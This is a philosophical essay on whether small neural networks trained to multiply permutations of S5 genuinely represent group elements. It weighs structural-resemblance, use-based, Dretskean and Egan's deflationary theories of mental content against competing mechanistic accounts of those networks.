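Suppose a trained network computes with the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). To conclude that it represents a and b in the philosopher's sense, we need a reason to think that preserving a group's structure is enough to give content to a state. Several philosophers and psychologists have offered one, holding that mental representations mirror the structure of what they represent. The mirroring they describe is a homomorphism or something close to it. If they are right, the algebraist and the philosopher mean much the same thing by "representation".

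### Numbers that stand for weights

The idea comes from the theory of measurement, which explains why we can describe physical objects with numbers. Take a collection of objects and a pan balance. Without using any numbers, we can find out which of two objects is heavier, and we can put two objects in one pan and weigh them together against others. A scale of weight gives each object x a number s(x) that matches both facts:

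```
s(x) > s(y)   exactly when x outweighs y
s(x and y together) = s(x) + s(y)
```

The second line has the same form as ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). (Weights do not form a group, because no object cancels the weight of another, but a homomorphism requires only an operation to preserve.) The second line lets us use arithmetic instead of weighing. If one bag weighs 2 kilograms and another weighs 3, we know that together they will balance a 5-kilogram bag.

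A scale represents only the structure that it preserves. Pounds and kilograms differ by a constant factor, so "twice as heavy" means the same on both scales. But the philosopher Robert Cummins points out in *More about Error*, a chapter of his book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), that the Fahrenheit scale cannot represent ratios of temperature. 80°F is numerically twice 40°F, but the same two temperatures in Celsius differ by a factor of six. The sign map on permutations likewise preserves only whether a permutation is even or odd.

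According to Plebe and De La Cruz (2018), in *Neural Representations Beyond “Plus X”*, measurement theorists in the 1970s established homomorphisms as the way to map things in the world to numbers. Philosophers who thought that mental representations resemble their objects then replaced the numbers with the mind. Plebe and De La Cruz think this lost an advantage of numbers, which are so well understood that measurement theorists could prove when a homomorphism exists and how far it is unique. The mind, they suggest, may be less well defined than the things it represents. This is less of a problem for a small neural network, because we can write down all its numbers and check which equations they satisfy.

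### Reasoning with a stand-in

In 1991, the philosopher Chris Swoyer gave the name "surrogative reasoning" to reasoning about a stand-in and transferring the conclusion to the thing itself, as we do when we add numbers instead of weighing bags. Swoyer argued that many apparently different kinds of representation, including several kinds of mental representation, depend on a structure that the stand-in shares with its object, and that this shared structure makes the reasoning possible.

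Cummins illustrates this with an example from Galileo, who drew time as a vertical length and velocity as a horizontal one, so that the area of a figure stood for the distance travelled. A body that moves at 3 metres per second for 4 seconds gives a rectangle with an area of 12. A body that speeds up steadily from rest to 6 metres per second over the same 4 seconds gives a triangle, also with an area of 12. Both bodies therefore travel 12 metres. The method works because joining two figures adds their areas, just as making one journey after another adds the distances.

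We can now state the case for saying that the networks represent group elements:

1. If operations on stand-ins can replace operations on the things themselves, the stand-ins represent those things.
2. They can do so when the map from things to stand-ins preserves the operation, because operating on the stand-ins then gives the stand-in for the result.
3. A group representation preserves the group's operation, since ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
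4. The trained networks compute with ρ(a) and ρ(b) in order to find ab.
5. So the networks represent a and b.

A group representation can completely replace the group only if we can recover each group element from its image. The standard irrep of S5 allows this because it is faithful, but the sign map does not.

Whether the claim about what the networks compute is true depends on which account of them is correct. If they use GCR, it is straightforwardly true. On Wu and colleagues' account, the neurons' weights still come from the matrices of an irrep, but the network compares inner products and never computes ρ(a)ρ(b). A defender of the argument can accept this, because any operation on the stand-ins will do if it leads to the right product. The coset account is harder for the defender to accommodate. It says that two numbers cancel exactly when ab belongs to a certain coset, so a relation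 inside the network still corresponds to a relation in the group. But someone who relied on this correspondence would no longer be deriving the network's content from a group representation.

The opening claim is the most controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* requires any acceptable theory of scientific representation to explain surrogative reasoning, as when a doctor uses an X-ray to reason about a patient's bones. We therefore expect representations to support such reasoning. But the argument depends on the converse, that anything that can support such reasoning is a representation, whether or not anyone or anything reasons with it.

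### Structure without use

Cummins comes closest to accepting that shared structure is enough for content. As Millikan (2021) explains in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Cummins holds that a representation is simply an isomorph, something that a one-to-one, structure-preserving map links to something else. It represents everything it is isomorphic to, and all of it equally. Cummins says that mathematicians use the word "representation" this way.

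Cummins requires an isomorphism, which is stricter than the algebraist's requirement because a group representation does not have to be one-to-one. The sign map, for example, takes the 120 permutations of five objects to 1 and −1, so it is not an isomorphism. But 1 and −1 form a group that is isomorphic to the two-element group of "even" and "odd". On Cummins's view, the two signs would therefore represent evenness and oddness, along with the elements of every other two-element group.

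Cummins holds that a representation can have content without being used. He writes that a theory of content "must abandon any form of the doctrine that meaning is use", because we need to distinguish how accurate a representation is from how well it works. An atlas map that leaves out many features can serve a reader better than a more accurate map that is too crowded to read. If usefulness determined accuracy, we couldn't describe the choice between these maps as a trade-off between the two. In Galileo's diagrams, one side of the figure is curved when a body's acceleration varies. According to Cummins, the figure's area still represents the distance, even though the geometers of the time couldn't exploit the representation because they had no general way to compare such areas.

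If shared structure were enough for content, it would be much easier to show that a network has states with content. We would only need to find the entries of ρ(a) in a lookup table, even if no later layer used them. Chughtai and colleagues' test, which removes the ρ(ab) part of the neurons' activity, would show whether the network relies on a representation, but not whether it has one.

However, the philosopher's sense of "representation" requires more than Cummins's does. Millikan explains that, for Cummins, an isomorph on its own isn't about anything and is neither correct nor incorrect. It is about something, and can be correct or incorrect, only when a system applies it to a target. Suppose a chess program builds an internal structure isomorphic to some board position in order to model the current position. The current position is then the target, and the program is wrong if the two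 positions differ. Cummins thinks that the mechanism's function determines the target, and a function is not a matter of shared structure. So he applies the algebraist's word to the mind by separating content from aboutness, which most philosophers treat together. Millikan suggests reading "isomorph" wherever Cummins writes "representation", and doesn't think the word is worth arguing over.

She does object to his claim that content is independent of how a system reads its representations. On his view, applying an isomorph to a target can be correct even if the system breaks down when using it, for example because the isomorph is upside down for that system. Similarly, in the experiments on trained networks, exchanging the left and right tables ruined the accuracy of networks trained on S5, although each table contained the same numbers as before. If structure alone determines content, the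 exchange did not change the tables' content. Cummins could reply that the networks were now failing to exploit perfectly good representations. But then the content of those representations does little to explain why the networks succeed or fail, and providing that explanation was the reason for attributing content to them.

### Structure with use

Most philosophers who emphasise structure also require something to make use of it. O'Brien and Opie are often cited for the view that the relevant similarity holds between relations, defended in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004). O'Brien explains the idea in *How Does Mind Matter?* A scale model has the same shape as the building it represents, which is a first-order resemblance. Mental representation can't generally work like this, because nothing in the brain turns red or spherical when someone sees a tomato.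 In a second-order resemblance, the relations among vehicles mirror the relations among objects, and the vehicles need not share any other properties with the objects. The rotations by 72k degrees resemble the numbers 0 to 4 in this way, since they have only the way they combine in common with the numbers.

O'Brien uses a thermostat to argue that this kind of resemblance explains behaviour. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and turns on the furnace. The temperature causes the strip to bend, and the degree of bending also mirrors the temperature. To see which fact explains the thermostat's success, O'Brien imagines each without the other. A strip whose shape matched the temperature through correlation alone would still control the furnace properly, but one that warmed and cooled with the room without changing shape would not.

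A neural network that assigns each group element a list of random numbers has activation vectors that depend on its inputs as reliably as those of a network that has learned an irreducible representation. But the random lists provide no basis for answering questions that were not in the training data.

Unlike Cummins, O'Brien says resemblance isn't enough to make something a representation. The vehicle also needs an "interpretation", which for a mental vehicle means an effect on how the system is disposed to behave towards the object. The thermostat's behaviour connects the strip to air temperature, rather than to anything else that varies in the same pattern, and the resemblance then determines which temperature each curve represents.

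The psychologist Randy Gallistel includes use in his definition of representation. In *Learning and Representation* (2017), he calls a representation a "functioning homomorphism". The homomorphism is a partial sameness in the mathematical form of two systems, and it functions when the representing system "exploits this parallelism to inform its interactions with the represented system". He used the same wording in a 2008 version of the chapter, where he traced the idea to his 1990 book.

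Gallistel's main example is dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding each movement to a running total. Displacements form a group, since one displacement followed by another makes a third, staying put is the identity, and going straight back is the inverse. The animal's brain has to preserve this structure. Gallistel points out that if the total shrank over time, the brain would represent the animal as getting closer to home while it sat still. In algebraic terms, the map would fail to send the identity to the identity. But he requires more than preserved structure. The total counts as a representation because the brain also uses it to set a course that takes the animal home.

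Gallistel also requires a causal connection between symbols and the things they refer to, and an experiment with rats shows why structure might not be enough to settle the reference. In *The Cultural and Evolutionary History of the Real Numbers*, which describes the experiment, Gallistel, Gelman and Cordes argue that rats record counts and durations with the same kind of internal magnitude. The psychologists Warren Meck and Russell Church had estimated that one extra item adds as much to this magnitude as an extra 0.2 seconds. They trained rats to choose one lever after a two-second noise and another after a four-second noise, then played them sequences of 10 to 20 short bursts. The rats chose the two-second lever after about 10 bursts and the four-second lever after about 20. On this interpretation, the same magnitude can stand for two seconds or for ten bursts, and it enters into the same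 arithmetic in both cases. The cases differ in whether a duration or a count produced the magnitude.

Gallistel's definition therefore depends heavily on the word "functioning", and even more on the causal requirement. A network trained on S5 satisfies the structural part if it contains a group representation. It also exploits the structure, at least if the evidence from removing the ρ(ab) part is sound. But it handles only arbitrary labels and scores, and it is hard to say what would count as interacting with a permutation or being causally connected to one. A defender might reply that the network interacts with the multiplication table through its training examples. The table would then be the represented system, and the definition would fit the network fairly well.

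Swoyer is harder to classify. He defines structural representation by common structure and uses reasoning to explain why it matters. But Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, lists him with O'Brien and Opie among those who think a system must use the correspondence to carry out a task. Either way, requiring use changes the argument about networks. The argument must now start from the claim that stand-ins represent things when a system actually operates on them in place of those things, and the evidence must show that the network both contains the matrices and depends on them.

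### Resemblance runs both ways

The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected to resemblance theories on the grounds that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. In a passage that O'Brien quotes, Goodman notes that a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke doesn't represent the painting, although they resemble each other equally.

Homomorphisms seem to escape this objection because they have a direction, but this reply works only when they are not one-to-one. The sign map, for example, takes permutations to signs, and no map in the other direction can recover the permutations. When a homomorphism is one-to-one, its inverse preserves the operation equally well. The map that takes each number k from 0 to 4 to a rotation by 72k degrees is one-to-one. We can multiply the rotation matrices to find a sum modulo 5, or add the numbers to find out how two of the rotations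 combine. By the argument above, if the rotations represent the numbers, the numbers also represent the rotations. The standard irrep of S5 is one-to-one too, so the reply to Goodman fails for the irrep that Chughtai and colleagues' main network uses most.

We can't tell from the direction of the map which side represents the other. In measurement theory, the map goes from the weights to the numbers that represent them. In Artiga's definition of structural correspondence, it goes the other way, from the vehicles to the things they represent. Algebraists do treat the two sides of a group representation differently, because they require the images to be matrices, but this is a convention about which kind of object to use. It even allows a group to represent itself, since if the group's elements are already invertible matrices, the map that leaves each matrix unchanged is a group representation.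 Goodman thought it obvious that objects rarely represent themselves.

O'Brien answers that interpretation provides the asymmetry. The painting affects how viewers think about the Duke, and the thermostat's strip affects what the thermostat does about the temperature. Cummins can say that the chess program applies its internal structure to the board, and Gallistel can say that the animal's brain uses its running total to cross the terrain. A defender of content in neural networks can say that later layers use the matrices to find a product, whereas nothing uses the product to get information about the matrices. These answers are reasonable, but they all appeal to something besides shared structure. Williams (2025) observes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that theorists rarely think a structural correspondence is sufficient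 on its own, partly because such correspondences are so easy to find.

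## The view that the structure must be used for a task

Saying that a system must use a structural correspondence doesn't tell us much unless we know what counts as use. In one sense, a trained network uses all its activation vectors, because later layers multiply them by weights, whether or not the vectors correspond to anything. Shea describes a narrower kind of use. On this account, finding matrices in the S5 networks isn't enough to tell us what they represent, because we also need to know how the networks compute the product.

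### Shea's conditions

Shea's central example is the rat's place cells. A set of cells that each respond to one location isn't yet a map, because nothing in it records which locations are near each other. But as a rat explores, cells for neighbouring locations become linked, so that one tends to activate the other. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that trace possible routes. If the brain picks the shortest sequence that ends at the food, the rat will take the shortest route.

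The links between cells correspond to distances between locations. In general, a structural correspondence is a mapping f from vehicles to things such that

```
V(v1, v2)   exactly when   H( f(v1), f(v2) )
```

Here V is the relation "activates", H is the relation "is near", and f takes each cell to its location. The definition extends to operations and to relations among three or more things, so it can also cover multiplication in a group. Correspondences of this kind are very easy to find, and Shea counts one as giving content only if it meets further conditions. Together, the requirements are:

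1. The vehicles stand in some relation V.
2. V matches a relation H among things that matter to the system's task.
3. Later processing is systematically sensitive to V.
4. The match between V and H helps to explain why the system succeeds at the task, and does so directly.

When all four conditions are met and relation V holds between two vehicles, this represents that relation H holds between the corresponding things. For example, one place cell activating another represents that the two corresponding locations are near each other, and this representation may be wrong.

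The word "directly" in the last condition excludes matches that explain success only through another match. Suppose the links between place cells also matched differences in brightness around the enclosure. That match would help explain how the rat finds food only because brightness happened to vary with location. As a rough test, Shea suggests asking which match would most improve the system's performance if it became more accurate.

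Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail the third condition. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches "higher than". But a monkey that hears a call reacts to it without comparing it with the others. On Shea's view, the calls still have content because each one correlates with a kind of danger and the monkeys act on that correlation, not because of the match with height.

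Shea also requires V to exist independently of how later stages react to the vehicles. Suppose a network has memorised every product in S5, using an arbitrary code for each permutation. We could define a relation that holds among three codes whenever the network responds to the first two with the third. This relation would match multiplication perfectly, but only because we had defined it by the network's answers. Without the requirement, any network that gave the right answers would count as exploiting the structure of the group, however it worked.

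The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, similarly argues that a relation between vehicles in a neural network represents a relation between things only if the network has an operation that exploits it. In a transformer, attention layers take the dot products of pairs of vectors, which makes the relations between the vectors available to later processing. Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, which compresses its input into a single running state and has no operation for comparing embeddings. The main S5 network has no attention layer either. It combines its two inputs only by adding L(a) and R(b) in each neuron and then applying the ReLU.

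### Two other explanations of a match

Williams applies these conditions to language models, where researchers have found many structural correspondences. Abdou and colleagues, for example, found that a model's activation vectors for colour words partly mirror the similarities among the colours themselves, although the model had processed only text. Williams points out two ways this could happen without the model representing colours. The match could be a coincidence that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour, or it could be a by-product of a match with something else. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that exploited only the statistics of words would mirror the colours too.

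To rule these out, Williams looks for evidence of two things. One is that processing is sensitive to the relation in question. Showing that the individual activations affect the output is not enough. An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick comes fairly close to showing this sensitivity. They isolated a vector that a language model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts led the model from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

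The other is that success depends on this match rather than on a rival one. Williams proposes testing this by changing the two matches separately. For example, writers may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so the arrangement of a model's vectors could follow either the real capitals or writers' habits. A researcher could shift the vectors towards one pattern and then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Chen, Gan and colleagues have done part of this. They moved a model's activations for a city away from those that fitted its real coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country, but they did not try the same with a rival pattern.

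### What the S5 networks exploit

For both Shea and Williams, a system's task depends on which outcomes its history has reinforced. Training adjusted the S5 networks' weights to raise the score of the correct product, so finding that product is their task. The remaining question is which relation the networks exploit to find it.

If the networks use GCR, the relation among the vehicles is that one matrix is the product of two others. This matches the relation that one permutation is the product of two others. The function f has to map matrices to permutations, which is possible for the standard irrep because it is faithful. For the sign irrep, f can only map 1 and −1 to "even" and "odd".

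The third condition is the difficult one because it requires the network to be sensitive to how the matrices multiply. Chughtai and colleagues' test of removing the ρ(ab) part doesn't establish that sensitivity, because it doesn't show how the network computes that part. If the network does multiply ρ(a) and ρ(b), the fourth condition is easy to satisfy. The matrices multiply as the permutations do, which would explain how a network trained on 40% of the multiplication table gets the rest right.

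On the coset account that Stander and colleagues defend, the networks use a different relation, the cancellation of two numbers. In the neuron that detects whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1, L(a) and R(b) cancel exactly when b moves that object to the place from which a moves it to place 1. A pair of neurons detects whether they cancel, and the output weights act on the pair's activations.

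Wu and colleagues' account also makes cancelling the exploited relation, but it gives the irrep a larger part in the explanation. For the same neuron, we can write the two numbers as

```
L(a) = w · ρ(a⁻¹)u        R(b) = −w · ρ(b)v
```

The two numbers cancel when ρ(a⁻¹)u and ρ(b)v are the same vector, and only then if w has a different inner product with each of the five vectors. Multiplying both vectors by ρ(a) turns this condition into u = ρ(a)ρ(b)v, which equals ρ(ab)v because ρ is a homomorphism. So the numbers cancel when ab takes the object in place 5 to place 1. The homomorphism therefore explains why cancelling is a reliable guide to the product, but the network only adds two numbers, and we multiply the matrices to prove that its method works.

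| Condition | If the network multiplies matrices | If it relies on cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Relation among the vehicles | One matrix is the product of two others | L(a) and R(b) add up to zero |
| Matching relation | One permutation is the product of two others | The place where b puts an object is the place from which a moves it on |
| Is later processing sensitive to the relation? | Shown for the sign, but not for larger irreps | Yes, through pairs of neurons that are off only when the numbers cancel |
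| Does the match explain success? | Yes, because the matrices multiply as the permutations do | Yes, if there are neurons for enough combinations of places |

Either way, the network exploits a structural correspondence with the group. But if the accounts based on cancelling are right, it exploits a different correspondence from the one Chughtai and colleagues reported. The one they reported would be a by-product of the kind Williams describes, since the activity of a coset detector also partly follows ρ(ab).

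The published interventions do little to distinguish cancelling from matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues reversed the signs in one table and then in both, and either mechanism would produce the results they found. With matrix multiplication, replacing ρ(a) with −ρ(a) changes the product to −ρ(ab), which ranks the candidates in reverse order, and replacing ρ(b) with −ρ(b) as well restores the original product. The difficulty of tracing any multiplication in the larger irreps is better evidence for cancelling.

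Whichever relation the network exploits, it seems to have begun exploiting it gradually. In Chughtai and colleagues' main run, the scores began to follow the standard character after about 50,000 passes through the training data, well before the network could handle unseen pairs. During this period, removing the components that GCR predicts hurt performance on the training pairs more and more. The network had therefore started to depend on the structure while it could still have answered those pairs from memory. Someone who accepts Shea's conditions should probably say that the structure gained its content gradually, not when the error on the test pairs fell.

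### Organised and structural representation

So far we have used an operation such as matrix multiplication in place of V. In a later paper, *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, Shea (2023) argues that computing with states that mirror a domain differs from representing the domain's relations.

A honeybee dances to show other bees how far away nectar is, with more waggles for a greater distance. Shea calls such a family of signals organised, because a systematic rule gives similar signals similar contents. But the bees don't compare one dance with another, so the relations between dances don't represent anything. In a structural representation, relations among the parts do have content, as when the gap between two points on a map represents the distance between two cities. Shea also describes nominal systems, which have neither feature. For example,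 Paul Revere's signal was one lantern for a British advance by land and two for an advance by sea. Nothing about the invasion made two lanterns more suitable than one for the sea.

Organised states are useful partly because they can interact. Shea imagines two neurons whose firing rates represent the number of objects in two collections, and a third neuron that fires at the sum of their rates. The third neuron represents the total, so the circuit performs addition. But no relation between the first two neurons represents anything. Their rates cause the third neuron's rate in a way that suits what they represent. Shea calls this a processing structure and thinks several theorists, including Gallistel, have confused it with structural representation.

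The multiplication step of GCR resembles this circuit. The network multiplies ρ(a) and ρ(b) to get a third matrix, which could represent the product, but no relation between the first two matrices represents anything. On this view, ρ(a) would get its content mainly from its correlation with a, as the firing rates do in the addition circuit. The homomorphism would explain why multiplying the matrices is a good way to find the product, but the network would not represent the homomorphism.

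The matrices of the standard irrep do form an organised family. The third step of GCR in effect scores each candidate c by how closely ρ(ab) resembles ρ(c), and the score rises with the number of objects that the two permutations move to the same places. The right answer scores 4 and a permutation that differs from it by one swap scores 2, so the right answer would still score highest if ρ(ab) contained small errors. Shea lists this kind of tolerance of error among the benefits of organisation.

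The inputs to the cancelling neurons are harder to classify. In the example above, the values for places 1 to 5 were 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Place 1's value is closer to place 2's than to place 5's, but place 1 isn't more like place 2 in any way that matters to the task. The order and spacing of the values are arbitrary, since Wu and colleagues proved that the standard irrep gives the right answer whatever w is. So for each neuron taken alone, the values are nominal, and it matters only whether its two input values match.

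Yet that match may itself be a structural representation. Shea discusses a contrasting case from vision. Our eyes turn inwards more to focus on closer objects, so the brain can judge an object's distance from the difference between two signals, one for the direction of each eye. This difference is a relation between vehicles, and later processing uses it. Shea denies that it is a structural representation, because the signals represent the directions of the eyes, whereas the difference between them represents the distance of an object. By contrast, if L(a) and R(b) each represent a place, their cancelling represents that the two places are the same, which is a relation between those places.

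One could object that the neuron is just another adder, and that any content belongs to its output rather than to the relation between its inputs. The case for structural representation is therefore not conclusive, but it is stronger for cancelling than for matrix multiplication. This is surprising because matrix multiplication seemed to give the group representation the greater role.

Some philosophers would draw the distinction elsewhere or not at all. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* notes that Gallistel's definition requires a relation to have a counterpart among the vehicles, but doesn't require the counterpart to have content of its own. On that definition, GCR could count as structural representation. Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are just analog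 representations, a category that includes liquid thermometers. Mallory replies that a medium can vary in many ways without the system having an operation that exploits the variation. Artiga (2026) doubts that structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the theoretical role recent work gives it. These disagreements are partly about terminology. They don't change the fact that a network can exploit a group's structure in its computations without having any state that represents a relation between group elements.

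### States recruited for what they indicate

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state can gain content through use, independently of relations among vehicles. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, illustrates this with a creature that feeds on hanging fruit. Suppose one of the creature's internal states reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. At first the state may not affect what the creature does. But if the creature gets food whenever the state leads it to raise its arm, learning will strengthen the connection between the state and the movement. The state then causes the movement because it indicates fruit, and for Dretske this makes it a representation of fruit.

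Dretske distinguished two ways of explaining what such a state does. In a thermostat like O'Brien's, the furnace comes on because the metal strip bends. The strip controls the furnace because an engineer connected the two, since the strip's shape indicates the temperature. Dretske called the first kind of cause a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause. What a state indicates is part of the second kind of explanation.

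In a thermostat, the content comes from the engineer's plans. Grzankowski thinks machine learning could produce content that doesn't depend on anyone's plans, because training can recruit states that no designer chose. Grzankowski's example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board. They found a pattern in the model's activity from which they could read the state of the board. When they altered the pattern to change a square, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. Grzankowski concludes that the model would meet Dretske's standard if the pattern affects its predictions because of what the pattern represents.

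The S5 networks fit this account quite well. L(a) indicates something about a, such as whether it is even or which object it moves to place 1, and training connected L(a) to the output because this information helps to identify the product. No engineer chose the irreps. A result by He and colleagues about random starting weights suggests how this recruitment might begin, although they proved it only for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Training seems to strengthen a weak correlation that exists by chance.

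But a network that had memorised the multiplication table would also fit Dretske's account. Its arbitrary code for each permutation would reliably indicate that permutation, and training would have connected the code to the right answers because the code indicated that permutation. Dretske's account may therefore show that a network's states have content, but it gives the group representation no special role in giving them that content.

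On a stricter view, neither kind of network would have content. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that a mechanism represents something only if it evaluates its information as well as performing a computation, for instance by checking whether two sources are consistent. They compare computation without evaluation to a typewriter, which responds to every keystroke but not to what the words mean. The S5 networks seem to resemble the typewriter. One group of neurons deals with the sign of a permutation and another with the standard irrep, so the two could in principle support different answers. The output layer would then add up their scores, and nothing in the network would respond to the conflict.

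## The view that the mathematics describes the network without giving it a mind

Egan holds that if a network multiplies permutations, we are right to describe its states as representing permutations, but that this description is a way of modelling causes and effects. Unlike most of the theories of content considered so far, her view leaves no further fact for researchers to discover about what the states really mean. Other philosophers accept that simple mechanisms can contain genuine representations, but deny that these are mental.

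### Egan's adder

We can write the condition that Egan's adding device must meet as an equation. Let f be the pairing of its physical states with numbers, and let p ∗ q be the state that the device is caused to enter by going into p and then q. The device adds if

```
f(p ∗ q) = f(p) + f(q)
```

The states might be voltages. If we pair 0.3 volts with the number 2, 0.9 volts with 3 and 0.4 volts with 5, then 0.3 volts followed by 0.9 volts must cause 0.4 volts, because 2 + 3 = 5. The voltages don't have to add up. This structure-preserving map takes physical states to mathematical objects, whereas a group representation takes group elements to matrices.

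To get a device that multiplies permutations, we replace the plus sign with the group's operation:

```
f(p ∗ q) = f(p)f(q)
```

For a network trained on S5, p is the input for the left-hand element, q is the input for the right-hand element, and p ∗ q is the state in which one candidate has the highest score. Each permutation is paired with three physical states, one for each role. The condition holds for nearly all of the 14,400 pairs. Egan points out that the adder requires some idealisation, because there are infinitely many numbers and any real device has finitely many states, but with a finite group we can check every case.

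Egan calls the objects that f assigns to the states their mathematical content. Anyone who describes a device as computing a function already treats its inputs as representing the function's arguments and its outputs as representing the values. In the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), a summary of her recent book, she discusses a system that subtracts vectors and writes that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". The description is justified if it captures how the system's states cause one another.

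A network that had memorised the whole multiplication table would also satisfy the condition. To distinguish it from one that uses a group representation, we have to look at the states between input and output. Egan counts the algorithm as part of a computational theory, so she can treat the dispute about the S5 networks as an ordinary scientific one. The dispute is over whether we should pair the neurons' activity with the entries of ρ(ab), as GCR implies, or with comparisons between inner products, as Wu and colleagues propose.

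These pairings are approximate, since the matrices don't fully account for the neurons' activity. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, argues that neural computation is an idealised model, which casts doubt on the claim that real systems literally compute. Egan replies that some physical systems do. Her reply is more convincing for the S5 networks' inputs and outputs, where the match is almost perfect, than for the matrices inside them.

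### What the gloss adds

Egan distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content, which concerns the world outside the system. Her main example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a filter smooths the image on the retina and calculates how sharply the brightness changes from point to point. The filter would calculate the same function in an auditory system. Marr's readers want to know how an animal sees its surroundings, so they say that the filter helps to represent edges.

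Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that a mechanism physically identical to one that responds to edges on Earth responds to shadows instead, and still helps animals to see. Theorists there would say that it represents shadows, although the mathematics is the same on both planets. Egan calls the talk of edges or shadows an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability that the theorist set out to explain. The gloss also lets us describe some responses as mistakes, as when a shadow on Earth triggers the response that edges normally produce.

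If we connected an S5 network to a machine that tracks five cups as someone shuffles them, we would say that the network's states represent rearrangements of the cups. If we instead connected the same network to a machine that plans the order in which to ring five bells, we would say that its states represent changes in the order of the bells. But the researchers didn't connect their networks to anything, so there is nothing for a gloss to describe. On Egan's view, the networks have only mathematical content, which consists of group elements and perhaps matrices or other intermediate quantities.

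Egan offers this as an alternative to two older views. Jerry Fodor held that mental states have their contents essentially, so that a state with a different content would be a different kind of state. Noam Chomsky held that the "representations" in theories of vision and language aren't representations of anything. Egan agrees with Chomsky that meaning isn't part of the theory, but she thinks he is wrong to dismiss the gloss, because without it we couldn't see that the theory explains vision.

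### Does the gloss explain enough?

A gloss that we add for our own purposes can't explain why a network succeeds on pairs it wasn't trained on, and Egan doesn't expect it to. She thinks the explanation comes from the function, the algorithm and general facts about the system's surroundings, which she calls the ecological component. For Marr's filter, one such fact is that sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects. For an S5 network, the nearest equivalent is that the unseen pairs come from the same group as the training pairs.

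Wu and colleagues' proofs of accuracy support Egan's view because no step depends on what the network's states are about. We need the multiplication table to determine which answers are correct, but we don't have to assume that the states refer to it.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, asks why the mathematical description fits the system in the first place. A realist about content can answer that it fits because the system computes with states that have content. Orlandi also doubts that mathematical content is a kind of content at all. Egan compares it to measurement, but nobody thinks that an object's mass is about the number of grams we assign to it.

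Orlandi's question has another answer for the S5 networks. Training adjusted the weights until the network gave the right products, and He and colleagues' theorem explains, at least for simplified networks, why this leads neurons to settle on irreps. Someone who accepts Shea's conditions could reply that a state's having content consists in its having been shaped by training to exploit a structure. Egan has objected that Shea's account makes contents "explanatorily otiose", as Shea puts it in a reply to reviewers. Egan thinks content has nothing left to explain once we have described the structure and how the system exploits it. Further experiments on the networks would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same account of how the networks work.

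Orlandi has a better case against Egan's claim that content depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on its context, but it doesn't follow that what it measures in a particular context is up to us. Similarly, if someone connected an S5 network to the cups, it would be reasonable to say that its states represented cups whether or not anyone found this description useful. The networks in the experiments had no such context.

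Another objection concerns the vehicles, which Egan regards as real. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists can't identify vehicles without assigning contents to them. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something, such as the onset of a cue, and revise their view of the signal and its content together. Content therefore seems to be part of the theory. Something similar happened with the S5 networks, where Chughtai and colleagues thought in terms of matrices, Stander and colleagues in terms of cosets, and the two teams picked out different vehicles. But matrices and cosets are mathematical objects, and Egan already allows mathematical content into the theory. The objection is stronger for brains, where the contents that guide the search are things like cues and faces.

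Some philosophers also object that Egan retains too much. According to *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, if talk of representations is only convenient labelling, we lose the main reason for positing them, and some cognition may have no content at all. Egan could reply that we still need the vehicles in the case of the S5 networks, because removing the part of the activity that follows ρ(ab), whatever we call it, ruins a network's performance.

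### Ramsey's job description

The philosopher William Ramsey, in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, asked what a state must do to deserve the name "representation". Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the question with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We could accept everything the physiologist told us about how kidneys work and still ask why any of it counts as representing. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. As Morgan explains it, our ordinary idea of representation sets three requirements:

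- The state is about something.
- It can misrepresent that thing.
- What it is about is relevant to what it causes.

A theory must also explain how a state meets these requirements without relying on anyone inside the system to interpret it.

Ramsey thinks that internal models can do this job but detectors can't. His example of a model is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road. The groove stands in for the road. The sensor in an automatic tap, by contrast, just turns on the water, as a handle would. Ramsey thinks most so-called representations in neural networks are like the sensor. On this view, the number L(a) in an S5 network might be only a link in the causal chain from a label to an answer.

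Morgan argues that the distinction between models and detectors does not hold, because any detector that reliably tracks something has states whose relations mirror relations in what it tracks. A car's oil light has only two states, but it measures the oil supply, though less finely than a gauge would. If we use Gallistel's definition of a representation as a functioning homomorphism, the light's simplicity limits how much it can represent but doesn't prevent it from representing.

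Artiga replies that this is true only if we don't require the system to use the relations among its states. Some crickets have cells that switch on when the cricket hears a bat's ultrasound. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off. If it fired 100 times faster instead, but still switched on at the same times, the cricket would escape just as often. The relation between the two firing rates matches a relation between sounds, but the cricket doesn't rely on that match.

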